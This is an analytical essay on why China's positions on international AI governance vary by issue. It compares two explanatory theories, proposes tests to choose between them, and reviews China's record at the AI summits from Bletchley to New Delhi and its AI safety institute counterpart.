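# Why China's AI Governance Positions Differ by Issue, and How Western Governments Should Respond

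## China's positions on AI rules and the dispute over their cause

China develops more advanced artificial intelligence (AI) than any country except the United States, and its government takes part in most international efforts to write rules for the technology. Its position depends on what the rules cover. In November 2023 China attended the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and signed the closing declaration alongside the United States and the European Union. But it opposes restrictions on hardware. In July 2025 an editorial in the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, responded to a US plan for tighter chip controls by accusing Washington of "pursuing a fantasy of maintaining AI hegemony through technological blockades" (quoted in Ren 2025, *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance*). That same month the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation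 Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, and promoted it mainly to developing countries. The founding members signed in July 2026.

### Two explanations

According to the threat-and-legitimacy explanation, Chinese leaders judge each AI rule separately, weighing the threat they see in it against the legitimacy they could gain by backing it. Talks on the safety of advanced models require little of China and give it a role in setting the rules. Limits on chips endanger its technological development and offer nothing in return, while an organisation for poorer countries brings prestige at small risk. The explanation does not assume a hidden plan, and it can be tested. If the threat or the reward changes on one issue, China's position on that issue should change, even if nothing changes on the others.

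The single-strategy explanation rests on how well China's positions fit together. A government that wanted to revise the international order in its favour would attend the safety meetings, since staying away would leave the rules to its rivals. It would oppose chip limits because they preserve the American lead, and it would court developing countries for their votes and markets. The US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) took a similar view in November 2026 when it wrote about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run the system. Most leading Chinese companies release their best models this way. The committee calls the practice "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence" and likens it to the spread of cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment through American telecoms networks. But the committee is writing about commerce,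 and it wants Washington to back an American alternative. Even if Beijing has a plan for spreading models, the same plan may not govern its diplomacy.

Both sides of the dispute agree that China wants to shape the rules for AI. *Shaping AI's Future?*, an academic article on China's role in AI governance, links this ambition to the decline of a maxim of Deng Xiaoping, who led the country from the late 1970s, that China should keep a low profile and never claim leadership. The financial crisis of 2008 set off a debate in China over whether the maxim was out of date, and Xi Jinping, in power since 2012, has called on the country to "lead the reform of the global governance system". AI looked like a good place to begin because nobody had yet written its rules, whereas the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had been hard to reshape for decades. The article also names domestic regulatory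 needs as the other source of China's interest. The dispute is over whether ambition dictates each of China's positions or is only one of the things its leaders weigh, and evidence that Beijing wants to write rules fits both explanations.

Diplomats have to act without knowing which explanation is correct. Suppose a Western negotiator wants China to report serious AI accidents. If the threat-and-legitimacy explanation is right, the negotiator should remove whatever Beijing would see as containment from the text and give China a visible role, and can expect the deal to have a fair chance of surviving a dispute over chips. If all of China's positions serve one strategy, Beijing will use the prestige it gains from the deal to advance its aims elsewhere. The West should then make cooperation on accidents depend on concessions in other areas, a tactic known as linkage. If the West wrongly assumes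 a single strategy, linkage could prevent an agreement that China would have accepted. If it wrongly rules one out, a separate deal could raise a rival's international standing and gain the West nothing in return.

### Whose legitimacy, and whose idea of a threat

Legitimacy here is both domestic and international. Domestic legitimacy is acceptance of Communist Party rule inside China, which AI can damage through the labour market. *Shaping AI's Future?* treats social stability as a pillar of the party's claim to rule and cites an estimate that up to 100 million Chinese workers may have to change jobs by 2030. International legitimacy is other states' acceptance of China as a rightful maker of rules. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) reports that Chinese scholars complain of "stigmatisation" by the West, and that many Chinese experts advise the government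 to look for partners in the Global South instead. The Global South means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, which do not act as one bloc.

Domestic and foreign audiences can respond differently to the same rule. China's 2022 rules on deepfakes require companies to label synthetic content and help the state control political material online. This protects the party at home but does little for its reputation abroad. An international transparency rule might raise China's standing but alarm the officials who manage information.

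Perceived threat is the harm that Chinese leaders expect to party rule, national security or technological development. It can differ greatly from the harm an outside analyst would calculate. Xi's usual word, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security", so it covers both a malfunctioning model and a foreign chip embargo. The worry about embargoes dates back at least to 2015, when the United States barred Intel from supplying high-end chips to Chinese supercomputing laboratories. By January 2026 the worry extended to chips that Washington was willing to sell. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the US approved sales of Nvidia's H200, one of its top AI chips, but to protect the domestic chip industry, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it. An analyst who considered only China's chip shortage would have expected the companies to buy quickly.

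American perceptions also lack a clear reference point. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and getting no clear answer.

The threat-and-legitimacy explanation becomes circular if analysts treat China's resistance as evidence that it perceives a threat, then use that perception to explain the resistance. They need separate evidence of the perception, and much of that evidence is what Chinese institutions say and write.

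### Who speaks for China

The most powerful of these institutions is the party leadership, meaning Xi and the Politburo, which sets the direction. Qiao-Franco and van Beek treat Xi's speeches as the authoritative guide to general policy, although he takes no part in daily policymaking. In 2018 he told the Politburo that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". Every other body has to work within statements like this, but this one is vague enough to allow strict regulation or hardly any.

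Formal plans from the State Council, China's cabinet, are more specific but still don't guarantee a result. The State Council promised a draft AI law in both its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, but more pressing economic problems then took priority. Qian warns that foreign readers often make the related mistake of treating ambitions in central policy documents as capabilities that China already has.

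The Foreign Ministry writes most of what other governments hear from China, including position papers, statements at the United Nations and replies to American measures. These statements are good evidence of how China will argue and vote, but weaker evidence of what will happen inside China, because the ministry does not regulate AI companies and carries out a foreign policy that the party leadership sets.

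The Cyberspace Administration of China polices the internet, and its rules on recommendation algorithms (2021), deepfakes (2022) and generative AI (2023) give the state grounds to fine companies that disobey. Because these rules can cost Chinese firms money, they are better evidence of what the party fears at home than position papers are. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology are responsible for building up research and manufacturing, so their documents are likely to favour development. Technical committees also issue non-binding standards, which show in some detail how officials think about a risk.

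The People's Liberation Army answers to the party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The Defence Ministry speaks to foreigners but does not command the army. A Chinese diplomat's assurance about military AI therefore means little unless the commission backs it.

Publications from Chinese think tanks and universities are not official commitments. In 2024 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution, released an expert draft of a model AI law, which has no legal force. An institute at Tsinghua University exists partly to supply ideas for China's role in global AI governance. Ren, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, calls for US-China cooperation in terms close to the government's own. Such texts help show which arguments officials tolerate, and they sometimes contain ideas that the government later adopts.

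Chinese companies speak for their own interests, under a state that can punish them, so their behaviour is often more informative than their statements, though it can be hard to interpret. Alibaba, which has long published open-weight models, kept its larger Qwen 4 closed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That looks like an ordinary commercial decision by a firm that needs revenue. The House Committee on Homeland Security could equally count it as evidence of a state strategy whose "monetization phase", it holds, has begun. That theory is difficult to test because both open and closed releases can be taken to confirm it.

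Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe Chinese AI policymaking as "highly contested". Disagreement between agencies makes one official's remark poor evidence of a single strategy. The single-strategy explanation could still be right, because leaders can impose a plan on ministries that disagree.

### What China signs

The form of a commitment matters as much as who makes it. A declaration, such as the one signed at Bletchley Park, is a political statement that creates no legal duty, so governments that sign it and then ignore it face only embarrassment. A UN General Assembly resolution is also generally a recommendation, but every member state can vote on it, so sponsors use it to show how many countries share their view. The UN Security Council can adopt binding decisions, but China and the United States can each veto them. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but it may contain no means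 of checking compliance, so a government can sometimes sign one without giving up much.

An export control is a national law that forbids the sale of certain goods abroad or requires a licence for it. It does not need the receiving country's consent, so China cannot negotiate the wording as it can with a declaration. China can protest, find other suppliers, retaliate or build the goods itself. Export controls are the main kind of hardware restriction, a term that covers any limit on access to AI chips, chipmaking equipment or computing power.

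### How far behind the United States China is

China's stake in all these rules depends partly on how close it is to the frontier models, the most advanced AI systems available at a given time. The best recent estimates put it about half a year behind. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that the top Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. The organisation was arguing that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down, which gave it some interest in a wide gap, but its estimate is close to that of a longer series from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one index. In Epoch's data, which run to models from December 2025, the Chinese lag since 2023 averages seven months and has ranged from four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, examined DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April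 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

Other measures make the gap look small. Business Today (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, gives the leading American model an advantage of 2.7% in March 2026. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 3% in October, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The March and May figures come from different tests and cannot both describe the overall gap that spring. Percentage differences in test scores also do not measure how far behind Chinese models are in time. On LiveBench, the test that Bloomberg used, the best DeepSeek model scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's best, but only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. On a broader index that Tom's Hardware cites from late November, the leading Chinese model scored 47 points and the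 leading American one 65.

Governments and their media have reason to pick the number that suits them. The state newspaper China Daily repeated the 3% figure within days in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, suspects that CAISI also has a political agenda. CAISI says the gap is widening, but The Decoder points to independent measurements in which it has stayed roughly constant.

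The gap also varies by skill. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But in a later, harder test, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target software in 41 attempts at writing an exploit, while the American models did so in 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards and called the results preliminary.

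Every figure in months gives the age of the American model that a Chinese one has just matched. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes this from the question most people care about, which is when the follower will match today's best model. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

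Computing power is China's larger weakness. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much as China, and expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Based on hardware alone, China should be some 13 months behind. The actual gap is smaller, largely because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. American companies are now working to block this. Tom's Hardware projects that the gap will grow to as much as nine months as they do so and as Washington restricts chip rental abroad.

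A country in this position has its own reasons to care about the dangers of frontier models, since it will probably be running equally powerful systems within a year. It also has more to lose than its rival from almost any limit on chips. Both explanations therefore predict that China will oppose hardware restrictions, so its opposition alone is not evidence for one over the other.

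## How threat and legitimacy could shape a government's position

The threat-and-legitimacy explanation is incomplete without a reason why Chinese leaders would see danger in one rule and not in another. *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order* (Weiss and Wallace, 2021) offers a theory of how an authoritarian government chooses which parts of the liberal international order to accept. That order consists of the institutions and norms that favour open markets, individual rights and rules that bind states. The paper's cases include climate change, arms control and the internet, but not AI rules, so applying the theory to AI assumes that the party treats a new technology much as it treated older issues.

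### Centrality and the three pillars

An authoritarian government can fall at any time, so its leaders watch for issues that could turn the public or rival officials against them. An issue's centrality is how closely the government ties it to its own survival. Leaders can answer a grievance with repression or with performance, which includes policy changes, payments to people who lose out, and symbolic gestures. The more central the issue, the greater the drawbacks of repression and the more likely it is to backfire, so leaders have to rely on performance. When the issue is international, they therefore put in more effort, act alone if necessary, and find it hard to make concessions to foreigners.

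An issue is central if people can easily connect it to the reasons the party gives for its right to rule. Weiss and Wallace identify three such reasons, or pillars, since Mao's death: nationalism, economic growth and public safety. Nationalism includes defending China's territory and regaining great-power status, but it also worries the party because nationalist movements overthrew China's last two regimes. Economic growth serves as proof of competence and pays for the police and censors. Public safety means protection from disease, disaster, crime and terrorism. After the government failed to disclose the danger of SARS in 2002 and 2003, Chinese leaders faced what the political scientist Yanzhong Huang judged their worst crisis since Tiananmen in 1989. According to Stanford APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, a report of a seminar Weiss gave on a forthcoming book, she has since renamed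 the pillars sovereignty, security and development.

An AI rule can affect the Chinese Communist Party's legitimacy in three ways. Losing access to chips could slow growth, a serious AI accident could damage the party's record on safety, and foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres could anger nationalists.

China's conduct on older issues mostly fits this pattern. No issue is more central than Taiwan, and Beijing has fired missiles in exercises, attached conditions to its aid, and pressed airlines and the Marriott hotel chain to change their websites over Taiwan. UN peacekeeping threatens none of the pillars, and China went from opposing it in the 1970s to actively participating by the early 2000s.

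The internet is the nearest precedent for AI. Party leaders have described control of online opinion as a matter of the party's survival, and China has worked to get international texts to include "cyber sovereignty", a state's authority over the internet inside its borders. China would probably be as firm about an AI rule on what chatbots may tell Chinese users, but it might be less firm about a rule on testing whether models can help with biological weapons.

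How central an issue is to a pillar of the government's legitimacy predicts how hard China will push and how little it will compromise, but not which side it will take. Its side depends on whether the rule helps or hurts that pillar, and on what other governments will concede. When a rule helps one pillar and hurts another, China's position can reverse.

### How China changed its mind on climate

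Weiss and Wallace use climate policy to show such a reversal. At the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, China resisted binding limits on carbon emissions, which its leaders saw as a threat to growth. At home, the government was trying to hide how bad the air was. In 2007, officials had pressed the World Bank to leave out an estimate that pollution killed 750,000 people in China each year.

The US Embassy in Beijing made air pollution harder for the government to play down. From 2008 it measured fine particles in the air and posted hourly readings on Twitter, over Chinese objections. In the autumn of 2011 its readings exceeded the top of the scale while the city government reported only slight pollution. Pan Shiyi, a property developer with more than 16 million followers on Weibo, ran a poll in which over 90% of 40,000 respondents wanted the government to monitor fine particles too. Within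 days Premier Wen Jiabao accepted that monitoring had to improve. The government issued new standards in February 2012. Xi later warned that environmental problems easily set off "mass incidents", the party's term for protests.

Burning coal produces both smog and carbon dioxide, so measures against one also reduced the other. In November 2014 Xi agreed with President Obama that China's emissions would stop growing by 2030, the country's first commitment of that kind. But in 2018, when a trade war with the United States and tighter credit put growth at risk, the government loosened its rules on industrial pollution, and the smog came back that winter.

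The case is useful because the evidence of the threat does not come from China's negotiating position, which avoids the circular reasoning that can affect claims about perceived threat. Embassy readings, a poll and a premier's concession all show rising alarm about smog before the deal with Obama. The case is weaker evidence that China will accept real constraints. The 2014 pledge let emissions grow for up to 16 more years, and the 2015 Paris agreement had no penalty for countries that missed their targets. China's solar and wind manufacturers also stood to gain from a world that burned less coal.

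### Heterogeneity and the arms-control cases

Heterogeneity is how divided domestic interests are on an issue. Division can be low because nearly everyone agrees, as on Taiwan, or because only one group cares a great deal. China has refused to join the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, which bans landmines. Weiss and Wallace cite research by the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston that attributes the refusal to the Chinese military, which wanted to keep using mines. The party also distrusted campaign groups' role in the negotiations. China's firm position on landmines therefore reflected what one institution wanted, and a foreign observer could easily have mistaken it for national strategy.

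Where interests conflict, the government bargains longer and keeps its promises less fully. The spread of nuclear weapons and missiles, for example, does not directly affect the party's survival, but some Chinese organisations profit from related exports. China helped redesign an Iranian reactor under the 2015 nuclear deal so that it would produce less plutonium, yet failed to stop exports of ballistic missile technology to Iran. Climate policy was also carried out incompletely, because local officials, whose promotions depended on growth, kept polluting firms open. In 2018 international investigators traced a rise in CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that China had agreed to ban, to Chinese plants that found the substitute too expensive.

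Heterogeneity, or division among domestic groups, makes a deal with China harder to negotiate and enforce but also gives foreigners domestic allies, so it does not make China more or less cooperative overall. Drawing on this in a seminar reported by Stanford APARC, Weiss expects foreign pressure to backfire on central issues that are uncontested within China, such as Taiwan. On central issues that divide domestic groups, such as the currency, she says pressure from many countries can strengthen one group against another. She expects pressure to work best on peripheral issues, unless a powerful group undermines what the government has agreed to.

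Chinese interest groups know that leaders pay attention to issues they consider central, so they present their own concerns as such issues. During the talks on China's entry to the World Trade Organization, the telecoms industry and its ministry wanted protection from foreign competitors. They won more of it than many other industries by warning that foreign internet companies would spread propaganda and help dissidents. A Chinese chipmaker has a similar reason to call Nvidia's products a security risk. Some of the threat that leaders perceive may therefore come from lobbying. That perception can still affect policy, but it could fade if the lobbyists' interests changed.

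### Outside options and indispensability

Johnston (2019), in *China in a World of Orders*, questions whether there is a single international order for China to support or overturn. He finds separate orders for military affairs, human rights, trade, the environment and information, and concludes that China supports some, opposes others and partly supports the rest. This finding is evidence against the view that China is uniformly hostile to international order, but it does not explain why China's support varies.

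*Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?* (Kastner, Pearson and Rector, 2016) explains China's conduct by its bargaining situation, starting with its outside option, meaning what it can obtain if it stays out of an agreement or the agreement fails. If the outside option is poor, China invests in the agreement. If it is good, China's conduct depends on whether others think the agreement can work without China. If they do, China accepts the arrangement and lets them bear the burden. If they consider China indispensable, it threatens to withhold its support until it wins concessions, which the paper calls hold-up.

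They first tested the idea on North Korea's nuclear programme and the regulation of international finance. *China's Strategic Multilateralism* (2018) added climate change and security in Central Asia. They find that China moved from acceptance to hold-up on finance, and from hold-up to investment on climate.

Weiss and Wallace attribute China's turn on climate to smog and the fear of unrest, while Kastner and colleagues attribute it to the strategic setting. The latter leave domestic politics out of their theory, though they accept that it has sometimes influenced Beijing. Weiss and Wallace reply that outside options often depend on domestic calculations. For example, a government whose voters or generals would welcome the failure of the talks can walk away more easily than one that needs a deal to calm the public. The two accounts can be combined if domestic politics determines how much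 an agreement is worth to Chinese leaders and the outside option determines how valuable it must be for them to accept it.

### An illustrative model

A simple sum shows how the parts fit together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has measured these quantities.

Value of supporting a rule = standing gained + risk reduced − capability forgone − domestic control exposed

Standing gained is legitimacy at home and abroad. Risk reduced is how much Chinese leaders think the rule would lower the danger, counting only the part that depends on China's support, because China would get the rest anyway. Capability forgone is the chips, models or weapons that China would give up under the rule. Domestic control exposed is how far the rule would let outsiders see or restrict the party's hold over information, data and the security services. Each term runs from 0 to 10.

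A government could be asked to support three different rules. A safety declaration states that advanced AI is dangerous and that governments should cooperate. A chip-location rule requires advanced chips to report their location so that inspectors can find large stocks of computing power. This is a form of hardware-based verification, which uses chips or data centres to check whether an agreement is being kept. A capacity-building resolution at the UN calls on richer countries to help poorer ones train engineers and build data centres.

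| Rule | Standing gained | Risk reduced | Capability forgone | Domestic control exposed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety declaration | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | +5 |
| Chip-location rule | 1 | 2 | 7 | 5 | −9 |
| Capacity-building resolution | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +6 |

With these scores, China would sign the declaration, fight the chip rule and sponsor the resolution. But if it had a better outside option, such as hosting a rival summit worth 6 points, it would skip the declaration, which is worth 5. Indispensability matters most for the chip-location rule. If Chinese data centres stayed outside the rule, it would not cover a large share of the world's AI computing power, so China could hold out for better terms.

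Suppose a serious AI accident frightened Chinese leaders, and the score for risk reduced by the chip-location rule rose from 2 to 8. The total would rise to −3, and China would still refuse. Suppose instead that negotiators redesigned the rule to cover American chips equally and have a neutral body do the inspections. Standing might rise to 3, capability forgone fall to 5 and exposure fall to 3. The total would again be −3 without the accident, but +3 with it. On these numbers, a Western government that relied only on fear or only on better drafting would fail, and might wrongly conclude that China would never agree.

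Adding the scores is probably too simple. Leaders might reject any rule that seemed to endanger the party's hold on power, so no amount of prestige could make up for a high score on domestic control. Adding the scores also assumes that everyone in the government would score a rule the same way. People's Liberation Army officers and Foreign Ministry diplomats would score the chip-location rule differently, and which group prevails can vary by issue.

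### A revisionist state could behave the same way

Now suppose Chinese leaders care only about replacing American leadership with their own. Their reasons would differ, so the totals might be +3 for the declaration, −8 for the chip-location rule and +8 for the resolution, instead of +5, −9 and +6. But they would still sign the declaration, fight the rule and sponsor the resolution.

Serious versions of the single-strategy explanation predict this kind of variety. Doshi (2021), in *The long game*, argues that China has pursued one grand strategy to displace the United States from regional and global order, through a sequence of strategies that each had military, political and economic parts. The earliest aimed to blunt American power. A state following such a plan might join an institution in one decade to weaken it and build a competitor in the next. Johnston's finding that China supports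 some orders and opposes others is compatible with Doshi's argument, because a grand strategy could determine which orders China supports.

There is evidence against the most ambitious versions of revisionism. In the talk that Stanford APARC describes, Weiss rejects the view that China is bent on global domination. She points to its limited support for Russia's war in Ukraine, where fear of secondary sanctions outweighed solidarity with another autocracy. In *Sino-centric Multilateralism*, Ng (2026) observes that the United States has cut funding and left several international bodies since 2025, and that China has not taken its place. But a patient revisionist might also avoid sanctions and decline to pay for institutions that others designed. Restraint that requires little sacrifice therefore cannot settle whether China is revisionist, and neither can the differences in its positions across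 issues.

### Five tests

Evidence helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Consider an analyst who thinks the two equally probable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China would sign a safety declaration with a probability of 90% if it weighs threat and legitimacy, and 80% if it follows a single strategy. Its signature would raise the analyst's confidence in the threat-and-legitimacy explanation only from 50% to 53%. For a lasting and verifiable limit on China's own models, the probabilities of acceptance might be 30% and 5%. Acceptance would then raise confidence from 50% to 86%, but refusal would lower it only to 42%, because refusal was likely under both explanations. The most useful evidence is therefore conduct that one of the explanations makes very unlikely.

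**Does China accept commitments that require sacrifice?** These are promises to give up something a state values, where others could detect a breach. If leaders weigh threat against legitimacy, they should accept some of these commitments when the danger worries them more than the loss, but refuse those that hurt a pillar of party rule. A revisionist government should accept them only when its rivals lose more or when it can easily recover what it gave up. The most informative case is a limit that requires China to give up at least as much as the United States.

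The Chinese Communist Party keeps considerable freedom to reinterpret the agreements it signs. When Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, Britain accused it of breaking the 1984 Joint Declaration, but China's ambassador insisted that his country had always kept its international obligations. Other governments could not rely much on a signed AI commitment until it had survived a change in the party's priorities.

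**Does China's conduct change in private?** A government gains little prestige from talks that nobody hears about. Under the threat-and-legitimacy explanation, Chinese effort should therefore drop in private on issues where prestige was the main reward, and continue where leaders fear the risk itself. On nationalist issues, privacy should make China more flexible. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, Chinese social media users called on the army to shoot down her plane, and a government facing that kind of public pressure can concede more easily in private. If China is instead following a single strategy, it should cooperate in private where doing so yields information or advantage, and do little elsewhere. Long, unpublicised work on a shared danger would count against a single strategy, but a drop in effort would fit both explanations.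 The main difficulty is that outsiders usually learn about private talks from participants, who want the talks to look worthwhile.

Analysts can test the threat-and-legitimacy explanation by checking whether China's positions change when the threat does, using the climate case as a model. The explanation predicts a change only on the affected issue. If China were following a single strategy, several positions should change together when the balance of power shifts. Analysts need to date the change in threat using evidence other than the change in position, such as an accident, a protest or an internal directive. They also have to rule out Kastner and colleagues' alternative explanation, that China might change its position because its outside option improved, even if its fears stayed the same.

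**Does China bind itself in the bodies it leads?** A government that leads an organisation can write rules for everyone or only for the other members. If the single-strategy explanation is right, China will keep a veto or an exemption for itself and use the body to gather supporters. The rival explanation leads to a less clear prediction, because China could earn more legitimacy by accepting limits that the members can see, but leaders who fear for their control would keep those limits away from central issues. Weiss and Wallace expect China's major new initiatives to avoid binding multilateral agreements, because the party prefers bilateral deals and wants to preserve its discretion.

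An analyst could therefore learn little from weak rules at WAICO, but strong rules that applied to Chinese companies would be hard to reconcile with a revisionist plan. An institution's wording can also be misleading. For example, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank that China leads, adopted language on environmental and social harm under international pressure, but this does not prove that its lending changed. A fair comparison would include American conduct, since the United States also chooses which institutions may bind it.

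If China's positions come out of bargaining among domestic interests, we would expect ministries, companies and the army to pursue different aims on contested issues, and China to keep its promises only in part. If the positions follow a single strategy, agencies might still differ over details, but we would expect leaders to correct any agency that damages the plan. Since agencies could disagree in either case, disagreement alone cannot show which explanation is right. The best evidence of bargaining is divergence that hurts China's wider aims and continues after the leadership learns of it.

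When China breaks a commitment, foreign governments may be unable to tell whether Beijing negotiated in bad faith or could not control its own officials, as Weiss and Wallace point out. China's missile exports to Iran are consistent with either explanation. Beijing's response can help distinguish them, including whether it punished the exporters and whether the punishment hurt anyone powerful. A unified position is also ambiguous, because one strong institution may have decided the matter alone, as the landmine case shows.

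### Can "strategic" explain anything?

No test could disprove the single-strategy explanation if it means only that China acts strategically, since almost every government pursues goals and adjusts its methods to the circumstances. Someone defending that version could interpret China's refusal of a limit as protecting its plan, its acceptance of one as lulling its rivals, and a quarrel between its ministries as a cover.

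The explanation can be tested only if its supporters say in advance what China's goal is, roughly when China expects to reach it, and what conduct the plan rules out. Doshi's version partly does this by naming an aim and a sequence. For AI, a supporter might predict that before 2030 China will not accept a verified limit that weakens it relative to the United States unless it gains something of similar value elsewhere. If China accepted such a limit without that gain, this version would be wrong. A supporter could still call the acceptance a temporary sacrifice, but would then have to say how long a temporary sacrifice can last.

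The threat-and-legitimacy explanation has the same weakness, because a model with four adjustable scores can fit any decision if the analyst sets them afterwards. The analyst has to set the scores before the decision and keep them even if China votes differently from the model's prediction.

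## China in AI safety summits and research bodies

At each of the four global AI summits between 2023 and 2026, China was free to sign the main text, attend without signing, or stay away. It signed three of the four texts and did not sign the most demanding one.

| Summit | Main text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
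| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Attended but did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The official texts from Bletchley and Seoul list their signatories. The evidence for China's signatures in Paris and New Delhi comes from press reports.

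### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government devoted the Bletchley summit to extreme risks from the most advanced models and invited China despite considerable controversy. Its list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions on safety. Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, spoke for the Chinese government and, according to South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), offered to help build an international "governance framework".

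In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China, and the European Union accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were most worried about cyberattacks, biotechnology and systems that escape human control. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to write national policies, which could "differ based on national circumstances". The declaration did not require any government to test a model, report an accident or restrict a company. China's only concession was to discuss these risks outside the United Nations, the venue it usually prefers.

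At the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further, accepting a role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of dangerous frontier models developed in their jurisdictions, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, such as when it could meaningfully help terrorists make biological weapons. Their AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that study and often test advanced models, would share test data and work on common guidelines.

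China sent officials, academics and company representatives to Seoul. The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), records that they joined the ministers' discussion of safety but does not list China as a signatory.

The ministers' statement at Seoul was no more binding than the Bletchley one, but it pointed towards outsiders examining Chinese models, which is a plausible reason for China not to sign. Another possible reason is that China had no safety institute through which to cooperate. Human rights language is a weaker explanation, because China had accepted such language at Bletchley. The ministers' statement also did not endorse "democratic values" or a code of conduct from the G7, a group of rich democracies. Those endorsements appeared in a separate declaration by leaders of ten countries and the EU. A missing signature does not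 always mean that a country objected, since Brazil and Ireland also signed at Bletchley and are absent from the Seoul list.

By the Paris summit, the agenda had widened beyond safety to include jobs, sustainability and access to AI. Beijing sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, who far outranked the vice-minister who had spoken at Bletchley. The summit statement, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces, applied only to civil uses and so left military AI to separate meetings. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists China as a signatory, while Business Standard (2025) reports that the United States and Britain refused to sign. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". China could therefore look more cooperative than the United States by signing a text that required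 almost nothing.

Signing the New Delhi declaration distinguished China even less. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists the United States, Britain and Russia among the other countries that endorsed it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities.

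China's record at the four summits shows that it will endorse general warnings about catastrophic risk, but that its support is less certain when a text mentions outside testing. The record is not evidence that China is unusually evasive, because neither China nor the countries that signed everything gave up chips, models or control over information at any of the summits.

### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

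Some of China's leading AI researchers campaigned for a Chinese AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs the campaign from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since the late 2010s. In May 2023 Chinese academics and industry leaders and their foreign colleagues signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced at Bletchley that November gave the Chinese scientists a model to copy. In June 2024 several Chinese panellists at a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence conference welcomed the idea of a national safety institute.

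The following month, the party leadership used the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social goals for the next five years, to call for a system to supervise AI safety. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations" but did not make clear whether the system would cover catastrophic risks. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then took the opportunity to set up institutions and websites, apparently in the hope of becoming the national institute.

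The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a coalition that includes Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Forming a coalition meant that the government did not have to choose one of the competing institutions.

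CnAISDA's influence comes mostly from the people associated with it. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, presented the association to foreigners as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. She described it as "established with government support", but Singer and colleagues could not determine which part of the government supports it or how closely.

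In June 2025, four months after its launch, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA advises the government and represents China abroad. It did not seem designed to test models itself, but several of its members do. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, checks for example whether models give out information on hazardous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of the members' tests is sometimes unclear.

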